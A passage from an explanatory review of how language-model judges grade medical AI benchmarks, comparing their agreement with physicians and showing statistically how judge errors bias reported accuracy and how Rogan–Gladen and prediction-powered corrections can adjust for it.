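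The higher figure does not validate the benchmark's strict accuracy, which counts only the top level as correct. If one physician calls a diagnosis exact and the other calls it mostly correct, the audit counts them as agreeing, but the strict score would depend on whose rating was used.

With the two-way division, the automatic scorer agreed with one physician on 69 outputs and with the other on 72. These counts imply that all three agreed on 67 outputs. Of the other 13, the scorer disagreed with both physicians on six, the first physician disagreed with the other two on five, and the second did so on two. By this measure the scorer was almost as reliable as a third physician, although it contradicted the physicians on 6 of the 73 outputs where they agreed. The paper does not report whether those six errors were too lenient or too strict.

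The audit also compared group averages, which matter more for a benchmark. In 21 of 24 comparisons between models or memory settings, both physicians and the scorer agreed on which group had the higher average. Each group had only 4 to 22 outputs, so this evidence is encouraging but weak.

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, changed what physicians had to read before each rating. Six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, written by physicians, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. They rated answers both as a whole and one sentence at a time. The table shows their agreement as Randolph's kappa, a variant that assumes guesses would be spread evenly over the possible ratings:

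| What the physicians rated | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Whether it communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges come from two ways of combining the sentence ratings. A false claim usually appears in one sentence, so physicians can check it there, but they need to read the whole answer to judge its relevance or notice a missing warning.

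Part of the gain for correctness may come from the choice of statistic, because Randolph's kappa stays high when raters mark almost everything correct. If two raters using a three-point scale each marked a random 95% of sentences correct, their Randolph's kappa would be about 0.86, although their Cohen's kappa would be zero.

The format also changed which answers scored highest. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians' scored lowest for correctness, at 0.78 against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they judged each sentence, the physicians' scored highest, at 0.99 against 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters marked the physicians' whole answers down for being short. If so, the raters shared a bias that their fairly good agreement on whole answers did not reveal, and a judge that copied the bias would also have agreed with them well.

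### The argument that matching physicians is enough

There is a reasonable case for accepting a judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other. Physicians' judgement is the best standard available for most medical answers, and when two physicians disagree about an answer, no judge can agree with both. Researchers would usually accept grades from another qualified physician, so it seems unfair to hold a language-model judge to a higher standard.

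Some judges agree with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with each other. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models and a second panel of physicians re-scored diagnoses that an expert panel had already scored. The jury's diagnosis scores correlated at 0.68 with the expert panel's, while the second panel's correlated at 0.40. The second panel's figure is much less certain because it is based on 30 cases, compared with 300 for the jury. Correlation also measures only whether scores rise and fall together, so it would be the same if the jury had added one point to every score.

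Borgohain and Mariathas apply a similar argument to GPT-4.1, HealthBench's judge. The judge's macro-F1 against physicians is 0.709, and physicians score between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the topic. They conclude that the judge's score mainly reflects disagreement among physicians rather than a weakness of the judge.

But a judge can agree with physicians more often than the physicians agree with each other. Suppose a judge always gave the shared verdict in the 77.5% of HealthBench cases where the two physicians agreed. In the other 22.5%, either verdict would match one of the two physicians, so the judge would agree with a physician half the time on average. Its overall agreement would be 77.5% + 11.25%, or about 89%. A judge that reaches only 77.5%, the physicians' own level, must therefore be wrong in about one in seven of the cases where the physicians agree.

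Raw agreement is an even weaker test than this suggests. The physicians marked 77.0% of criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them almost exactly as often as they agree with each other. Macro-F1 and kappa would detect such a judge, but they are much worse at detecting one that grades with some skill but favors one verdict.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

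Suppose that a large panel of physicians accepts 500 of 1,000 answers. Another physician and a judge then grade the same answers, and each disagrees with the panel on 150:

| Grader | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 75 | 75 | 85% | 0.70 | 50% |
| Judge | 150 | 0 | 85% | 0.70 | 65% |

The judge is exactly as good as the physician by both measures of agreement, yet it overstates accuracy by 15 points.

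A real physician's errors would not split so evenly. But if they are random, grading more answers shrinks the typical error in the physician's accuracy figure from about 4 points with 100 answers to 0.4 points with 10,000, while the judge's figure would stay about 15 points too high.

*SycoEval-EM* (2026) tests whether models give in to patients in simulated emergency consultations. Two clinicians and a panel of three judges classified 95 conversations. The judges' majority verdict had a kappa of 0.874 with one clinician and 0.771 with the other, which most readers would consider good. But the judges found that the model had appropriately refused the patient in 55.8% of conversations, compared with 49.5% and 44.2% for the clinicians. The reported figures imply 6 disagreements with the first clinician and 11 with the second, and in all 17 the judges found an appropriate refusal where the clinician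 did not.

The likely cause is a third category, avoidance. The clinicians used it for 5 and 10 conversations, and the judges' majority verdict never did.

In all five conversations where the clinicians disagreed about whether the refusal was appropriate, the first clinician was more generous. Individual physicians can be strict or lenient, just as language-model judges can, and the "as good as physicians" argument is stronger if the alternative to a judge is one physician grading everything.

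In HealthBench, the physician's identity explains only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, but this corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points in the share of criteria that physicians accept. It is therefore common for a physician's acceptance rate to be 7 points above or below average. If one such physician graded a whole benchmark, the score would be off by about 7 points, however many answers the benchmark contained. If 186 physicians shared the work equally, their individual tendencies would shift the score by only about half a point.

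A better test of a judge therefore compares average scores as well as agreement. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, make this possible with 9,217 physician scores from seven studies. They gave three commercial models the scoring guides that the physicians had used. The table shows the judge that agreed best with physicians on three of the tasks:

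| Cases | Judge | Agreement with physicians | Physicians' agreement with each other | Judge's average score | Physicians' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark Diagnostic Cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% | 74% | 74% |
| Emergency department | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% | 82% | 78% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% | 80% | 88% |

Gemini and Claude both pass the usual test in the first two rows. Gemini also matches the physicians' average, while Claude's average is 4 points too high, even though its agreement with the physicians is much higher than Gemini's. A 4-point gap between two physicians would be unremarkable if they vary as much on these cases as on HealthBench. Claude's gap is harder to excuse on the *New England Journal* cases, where its average was 71%, 17 points below the physicians'. Claude was the most lenient of the three judges on the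 emergency cases and the harshest on the *New England Journal* cases, so checking a judge on one task is little help in predicting how it will grade another.

### Which physicians set the standard

A judge can look accurate when compared with one physician and lenient when compared with another. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, two independent clinicians decided whether 50 responses dealt appropriately with information missing from the patient's account. One accepted 52% and the other 70%. The four judges accepted 76% on average, which is 24 percentage points more than the first clinician but only 6 more than the second. If the study had recruited only the second clinician, its evidence of leniency would have been much weaker.

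The summaries study shows that a judge can look considerably better when validated against lay raters than against experts. On the study's three simpler datasets, GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority on 51% of pairs and with two people without medical training on 64%. The experts and the lay pair agreed with each other on only 38%. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training had relied on feedback from non-experts, who value readability.

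Researchers can also train a judge to follow a particular group of physicians. Buckley and colleagues trained PrecepTron, a version of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. On the *New England Journal* cases, its agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92%, equal to the physicians' agreement with each other. But such a judge also learns the group's leniency. Buckley and colleagues found that PrecepTron had given full marks to a doubtful diagnosis, and suggest that it may have learned this generosity from the physician whose grades it was trained to reproduce.

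They propose using this to test published conclusions, for example by retraining the judge on specialists' grades instead of generalists' and scoring the same answers again. If a model's accuracy changed a great deal, the original figure would have depended heavily on who did the grading, even if the judge had agreed closely with the generalists.

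## How much do judge errors distort reported accuracy, and can they be corrected?

If physicians have measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity, simple arithmetic shows how far a published score is likely to be from the truth. Let t be a model's true accuracy, the share of its answers that physicians would accept. The judge accepts a share s of the correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects a share c of the wrong ones (its specificity), so it wrongly accepts 1 − c of them. On average, the published accuracy p will be:

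p = s × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t)

Reported accuracy includes both the correct answers that the judge accepts and the wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. Suppose a model is right on 55% of cases, and the judge accepts 98% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of wrong ones (its specificity). The reported accuracy is then 0.98 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 62.9%, about 8 points too high.

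The size of the error depends on the model being graded. The table compares this lenient judge with a strict one whose sensitivity and specificity are the other way round:

| True accuracy | Published by the lenient judge | Published by the strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35.6% (+15.6) | 17.6% (−2.4) |
| 40% | 51.2% (+11.2) | 33.2% (−6.8) |
| 55% | 62.9% (+7.9) | 44.9% (−10.1) |
| 70% | 74.6% (+4.6) | 56.6% (−13.4) |
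| 95% | 94.1% (−0.9) | 76.1% (−18.9) |

The lenient judge inflates reported accuracy most for weak models, because they produce more wrong answers that it can accept. The strict judge lowers reported accuracy most for strong models, because they produce more correct answers that it can reject.

False acceptances and false rejections cancel out when a model's true accuracy is t = (1 − c) / (2 − s − c), where s is the judge's sensitivity and c is its specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the published score is too high below that accuracy and too low above it. This balance occurs at 91% for the lenient judge, so it overstates the accuracy of almost any model. For the judge of the Polish medical exams, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 84%, it occurs at about 51%. That judge would add 7 points to the score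 of a model that is right 30% of the time and take 6 points from one that is right 70% of the time.

With 1,000 answers, the usual 95% interval around the lenient judge's 62.9% runs from 59.9% to 65.9%, which excludes the true 55%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals calculated from a judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the crossing point.

Judge errors can distort comparisons between systems even when the judge agrees closely with physicians. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated studies that compare systems using a judge's raw scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was highest when the judge's agreement with humans was "almost perfect". For yes-or-no verdicts checked with Cohen's kappa, some risk remained.

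### Smaller gaps and false rankings

If a judge has the same sensitivity (s) and specificity (c) for two models, the published gap between them is the true gap multiplied by s + c − 1, which is known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It is 0.78 for the lenient judge, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 7.8. It is 0.38 for the judge that produced the published scores in the nasopharyngeal cancer benchmark by Wang and colleagues, so a 10-point gap in criteria met would shrink to less than 4.

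Shrinking the gap leaves the order of the models unchanged, although chance can more easily hide a small difference. The order can change if one model's wrong answers are harder to recognise. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of near-misses and no other wrong answers. Near-misses make up a quarter of model A's wrong answers and three-quarters of model B's, so the judge's specificity is 90% for A and 70% for B:

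| | True accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 98% | 90% | 62.8% |
| Model B | 55% | 98% | 70% | 67.4% |

Model A is 5 points better but appears 4.6 points worse. The judge graded every near-miss the same way, so a check for favouritism towards one developer's models would find none.

### Reversing the formula

Solving the formula for t gives an estimate of the true accuracy:

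t = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges, estimating s and c from a calibration sample graded by humans.

Suppose a judge accepts 760 of a model's 1,000 answers. To calibrate the judge, physicians identify 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The judge accepts 98 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones, so its sensitivity s is 0.98 and its specificity c is 0.80. The model's corrected accuracy is (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.78, or 71.8%.

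This estimate is uncertain because the benchmark has a limited number of answers and the calibration sample is small. Lee and colleagues give the variance as:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of benchmark answers, m₀ the number of wrong calibration answers and m₁ the number of correct ones. In the example, the three terms inside the square brackets are:

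| Source of uncertainty | Value | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 benchmark answers | 0.000182 | 44% |
| Specificity, from 100 wrong answers | 0.000127 | 31% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 correct answers | 0.000101 | 25% |

Dividing their sum by 0.78² gives a variance of 0.000675. The 95% interval is 1.96 times the square root of that, or ±5.1 points, so the true accuracy is probably between about 67% and 77%. Lee and colleagues recommend adjusting the interval slightly for small samples. The usual interval for the raw score of 76% is only ±2.6 points because it ignores the judge's errors.

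The number of benchmark answers is the largest single source of uncertainty, although the two calibration terms together are larger. More physician labels alone therefore cannot halve the interval. Even with unlimited labels, 1,000 benchmark answers would leave it at ±3.4 points. These combinations would reduce it to about ±2.5:

| Benchmark answers | Calibration labels needed |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 800 |
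| 10,000 | about 540 |
| Unlimited | about 450 |

Many medical benchmarks are too small for this. The Microsoft benchmark has 304 cases, so with the same judge and score, the interval would be at least ±6 points no matter how many answers physicians labelled.

The correction can also give impossible values when the judge is poor or the sample is unrepresentative by chance. If the lenient judge accepted only 18% of a model's answers, the formula would give a true accuracy of −2.6%. Lee and colleagues replace negative values with zero, but a negative result suggests that chance has distorted the estimates or that the judge's specificity is higher on this model's answers than on the calibration sample.

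### How many labels are worth collecting?

Physicians could estimate accuracy without a judge by grading a random sample of answers themselves. A judge saves work only if its corrected estimate is more precise than the estimate physicians would get on their own from grading the same number of answers.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) work out how to divide a fixed number of calibration labels between correct and wrong answers. The best ratio of correct to wrong is:

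t × √(s(1 − s)) : (1 − t) × √(c(1 − c))

In the example above, the ideal ratio is 47 to 53, so equal numbers are close to ideal. For a model that is right on only 20% of cases, the ideal with the same judge is about 11 wrong answers for each correct one. Since nobody knows s and c in advance, Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten correct and ten wrong answers and use it to plan the rest.

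But physicians can't tell which answers are wrong until they grade them. If 28% of the answers are wrong, they have to grade about 355 to find 100 wrong ones. Without any judge, those 355 grades would give an interval of ±4.7 points, slightly narrower than the ±5.1 from the sample of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. Using all 355 in the Rogan–Gladen correction also gives about ±4.7, so in this example the judge would have saved the physicians no work.

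In other cases, whether the correction saves labels depends mainly on the judge's accuracy. If half of a model's answers are correct and the number of judged answers is unlimited, Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that sensitivity and specificity must both exceed about 85% for the correction to save labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

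The judge used for the Polish exams also narrowly fails this test. At its measured error rates, with 30% of answers correct, the Rogan–Gladen correction would need about a third more physician labels than direct grading to reach the same precision.

Choi and colleagues tested eight models as judges of one another's answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. On text questions, using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed for only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and tested model, even if finding enough correct and wrong answers took no effort. On questions with images, it did so for none of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as grading GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often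 as Claude Sonnet 5.

These judges did not have the answer key, so they had to work out each answer themselves. A judge that compares a diagnosis with a reference has an easier task and should do better. When a clinician checked the GPT-5.1 judge on 200 final diagnoses, it had a sensitivity of 98% and no false acceptances. If it performed as well on a full benchmark, it would easily reduce the number of labels needed.

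### Correcting by the average error

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. Physicians grade a random sample of the benchmark's answers, and researchers calculate how much the judge's grades overstated accuracy on that sample. They then subtract that amount from the accuracy calculated from the judge's grades on the other answers.

Suppose physicians and the judge grade the same 200 randomly chosen answers. The physicians accept 144. The judge wrongly accepts 11 and wrongly rejects 3, so it accepts 152 and overstates accuracy by 4 percentage points. If the judge accepts 76% of the remaining 1,000 answers, subtracting those 4 points gives a corrected accuracy of 72%.

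A refined version called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

corrected accuracy = physicians' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the physicians' grades. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge receives little weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples even the basic method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ is at least as precise as the basic method. Their formulas give these intervals for a model that is right on 72% of cases, the lenient judge, 200 random physician grades and 1,000 other answers:

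| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Physicians' 200 grades alone | ±6.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.1 points |

Without a judge, physicians would have to grade about 460 answers to estimate accuracy to within ±4.1 points. The case for using a judge is therefore stronger here than in the Rogan–Gladen calculation, although both use the same judge and physicians.

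The difference between methods is much larger when the judge is poor. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, treating a random 10% of the votes as known. The two judges were weak, with values of J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were on average 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100, with Rogan–Gladen. The raw verdicts gave much narrower intervals, but for three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair they never contained the true result.

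As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. These values matter because, under the PPI++ formula, a judge that grades an unlimited number of answers reduces the number of physician labels needed by 40% at 0.4 but by only 20% at 0.2. The lenient judge in the example reaches 0.68. The Polish judge reaches about 0.43, so it could save labels with PPI++ even though it would waste them with Rogan–Gladen.

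Very small samples remain a problem for every method, because λ has to be estimated from them. Arawjo's software will not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels.

### What each method assumes

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers being scored. The calibration sample of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers doesn't meet this requirement. It has a larger share of wrong answers than the benchmark, so it exaggerates the judge's leniency there. The judge made 20 false acceptances and 2 false rejections on the sample, overstating accuracy by 9 points. Subtracting 9 points from 76% gives 67%, almost 5 points below the correct figure.

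The Rogan–Gladen correction works even when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration and test sets, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. Lee and colleagues simulated a benchmark with a true accuracy of 50% and calibration samples with accuracies from 25% to 75%. Their correction's estimates stayed close to 50% throughout, while prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two accuracies differed. They argue that this matters in practice because researchers often label a calibration set once and keep using it as new test data arrive.

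Their argument holds if the judge's error rates stay fixed, but those rates may change along with the accuracy. Harder cases probably produce more near-misses, which would lower the judge's specificity and bias this correction too. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for different groups of answers, such as short and long ones. A medical benchmark could do the same by specialty, though each specialty would need its own labels.

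Both methods also treat the human labels as the truth, so a strict physician's labels produce a lower corrected score than a generous physician's.

### Borrowing error rates from another model

Physicians could save time by measuring the judge's error rates on one model's answers and using them in the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct every model's score. But this shared correction divides every published gap between models by the same J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so it can widen a gap but cannot fix the order of two models that the judge ranked wrongly.

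In the earlier example of models A and B, suppose physicians had measured the judge's error rates only on B's answers. Applying those rates to A gives a corrected accuracy of (0.628 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 48.2%, although A's true accuracy is 60%. B's corrected accuracy is 55%, which is right. The correction therefore widens B's false lead from 4.6 points to 6.8 while making the result look more trustworthy.

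Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for the error when borrowed rates are used:

error = [t × (own s − borrowed s) − (1 − t) × (own c − borrowed c)] / borrowed J

For model A this is −(0.40 × 0.20) / 0.68, or −11.8 points. Because of the division by J, a small mismatch has a larger effect when the judge is poor.

Fiedler also found such a reversal in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate:

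| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, using Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, using each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, using labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided the false conclusion, but their interval was too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ clearly put Gemma ahead, and it overestimated the lead by about 10 points. A second judge produced almost the same overestimate with the same split of the questions into calibration and test sets, so an unlucky split may be the cause.

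The judge was exceptionally poor on Gemma's biology answers, with a J of 0.09, and a diagnostic judge with a reference answer would probably do better. But Fiedler found a milder version of the problem on mathematics questions, where the judge was better and its J did not differ significantly between the models. The models were actually 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The lack of a significant difference in J is therefore only weak evidence that sharing error rates is safe.

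Prediction-powered inference does not solve this problem. Fiedler shows that when it uses labels on one model's answers to correct another model's score, and λ is chosen to avoid bias, it is identical to the Rogan–Gladen correction. To compare models reliably, physicians need to label some answers from every model.

The same danger exists in medicine. Correcting GPT-4o's grades with error rates measured on DiagGym's invented examination results would have removed almost none of the 48 points by which GPT-4o overstated Qwen2.5-72B's score.

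### When the sample comes from accepted and rejected answers separately

If physicians re-grade equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers, a correction has to allow for the benchmark's different mix. The simplest solution is to use the two rates that the sample measures directly:

corrected accuracy = p × (share of accepted answers that physicians confirm) + (1 − p) × (share of rejected answers that physicians would accept)

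*Adapt or Calibrate?* applies this to free-form answers about medical images. On a set of pathology questions, its GPT-5-mini judge accepted 17.95% of 13,755 answers. An annotator who was not a clinician re-graded 50 accepted and 50 rejected answers and found 49 of the accepted and 3 of the rejected answers correct. The corrected accuracy is 0.1795 × 0.98 + 0.8205 × 0.06 = 22.5%, so the judge understated accuracy by 4.6 percentage points.

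Sensitivity calculated from the same 100 answers needs to be weighted, because they are not a random sample. The judge accepted 49 of the 52 answers that the annotator considered correct, an unweighted sensitivity of 94%. Rejected answers outnumber accepted ones by more than four to one in the full set, so the 3 that the judge rejected represent many more. Weighting lowers the sensitivity to 78%. Putting the unweighted sensitivity and specificity into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a corrected accuracy of 17.2%, which moves the score in the wrong direction.

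*Don't Match the Noise* (2026) sets out the general rule of weighting each labelled answer by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the pathology set, each re-graded answer that the judge had accepted counts as about 49 answers, and each one it had rejected counts as about 226. The same rule works for samples that over-represent difficult cases or one specialty, provided the researchers recorded each answer's chance of selection.

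Even with weighting, a small sample leaves the corrected accuracy uncertain. Finding 3 correct answers among 50 rejections is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.3% to 16.5%, which puts the corrected accuracy between about 19% and 31%. When a judge rejects most answers, physicians should spend most of their time on the rejections. Fang and colleagues sampled five acceptances and five rejections per model, so their sample also needs weights before its 68.7% confirmation rate can be used to correct a score.

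Labelling the same number of answers from each group can be inefficient even with the right weights. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's confidence, then simulated labelling 200 of them. Sampling equally from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 points. Sampling each group in proportion to its size reduced the error to 2.46, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Most answers fell into one large high-confidence group, so equal sampling used too many labels on the small groups.

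Physicians also should not use the verdicts so far to choose which answers to label next, unless the analysis accounts for it. Most methods that combine a judge with human labels assume that earlier human verdicts do not affect which answers are sampled, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

### What a benchmark has to publish

Readers cannot correct a score using only the judge's rate of agreement with physicians. With 88% agreement, for example, GPT-4o's reported accuracy of 31.55% in MedRoundsQA would mean a true accuracy of about 20% if every disagreement was a false acceptance, and about 44% if every one was a false rejection.

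Fiedler recommends that papers state whether scores are raw or corrected, describe the calibration sample and report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals. For a medical benchmark, readers would need the following:

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of answers and share accepted by the judge, for each model | Start the correction from the right raw score |
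| Counts of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepted and rejected, for each model | Calculate either correction and see the direction of the errors |
| How researchers chose the answers for physicians to grade | Decide whether the counts need weights |
| Who graded them, under which acceptance rule, and how they settled disagreements | Know whose standard the corrected score represents |
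| Judge model and version, full grading prompt and settings | Check that the error rates belong to the judge that produced the scores |
| Individual verdicts, with case numbers | Compare models on the same cases and calculate intervals |

Readers need the counts more than the percentages because they can't calculate an interval without them. They also need the case numbers because several models answer the same cases, and a difficult case may mislead the judge about all of them. Treating those answers as independent would give the wrong interval for a comparison. Fiedler avoids this by repeatedly drawing random sets of cases, keeping both models' answers to each case together, and recalculating the result each time.

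*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study outside medicine, shows that a paper can report its judge's errors and the correction for them in little space. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made a similar point. The study reports that GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction, describes how it calculated the intervals, and states that the correction assumes constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs. Readers who doubt that assumption can put other rates into the formula.

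The main drawback is having to label answers from every model. For the fifteen models in MedRoundsQA, labelling 200 answers each would mean 3,000 labels, or 50 hours at a minute per answer, compared with almost 350 hours to grade everything. With a judge like the lenient one above, those labels would be enough to estimate each model's accuracy to within about 4 points. They would not reliably rank models with similar accuracy, because the difference between two models would be uncertain by about 6 points if the errors in their estimates were independent. Having physicians grade both models on the same cases would usually reduce that uncertainty.
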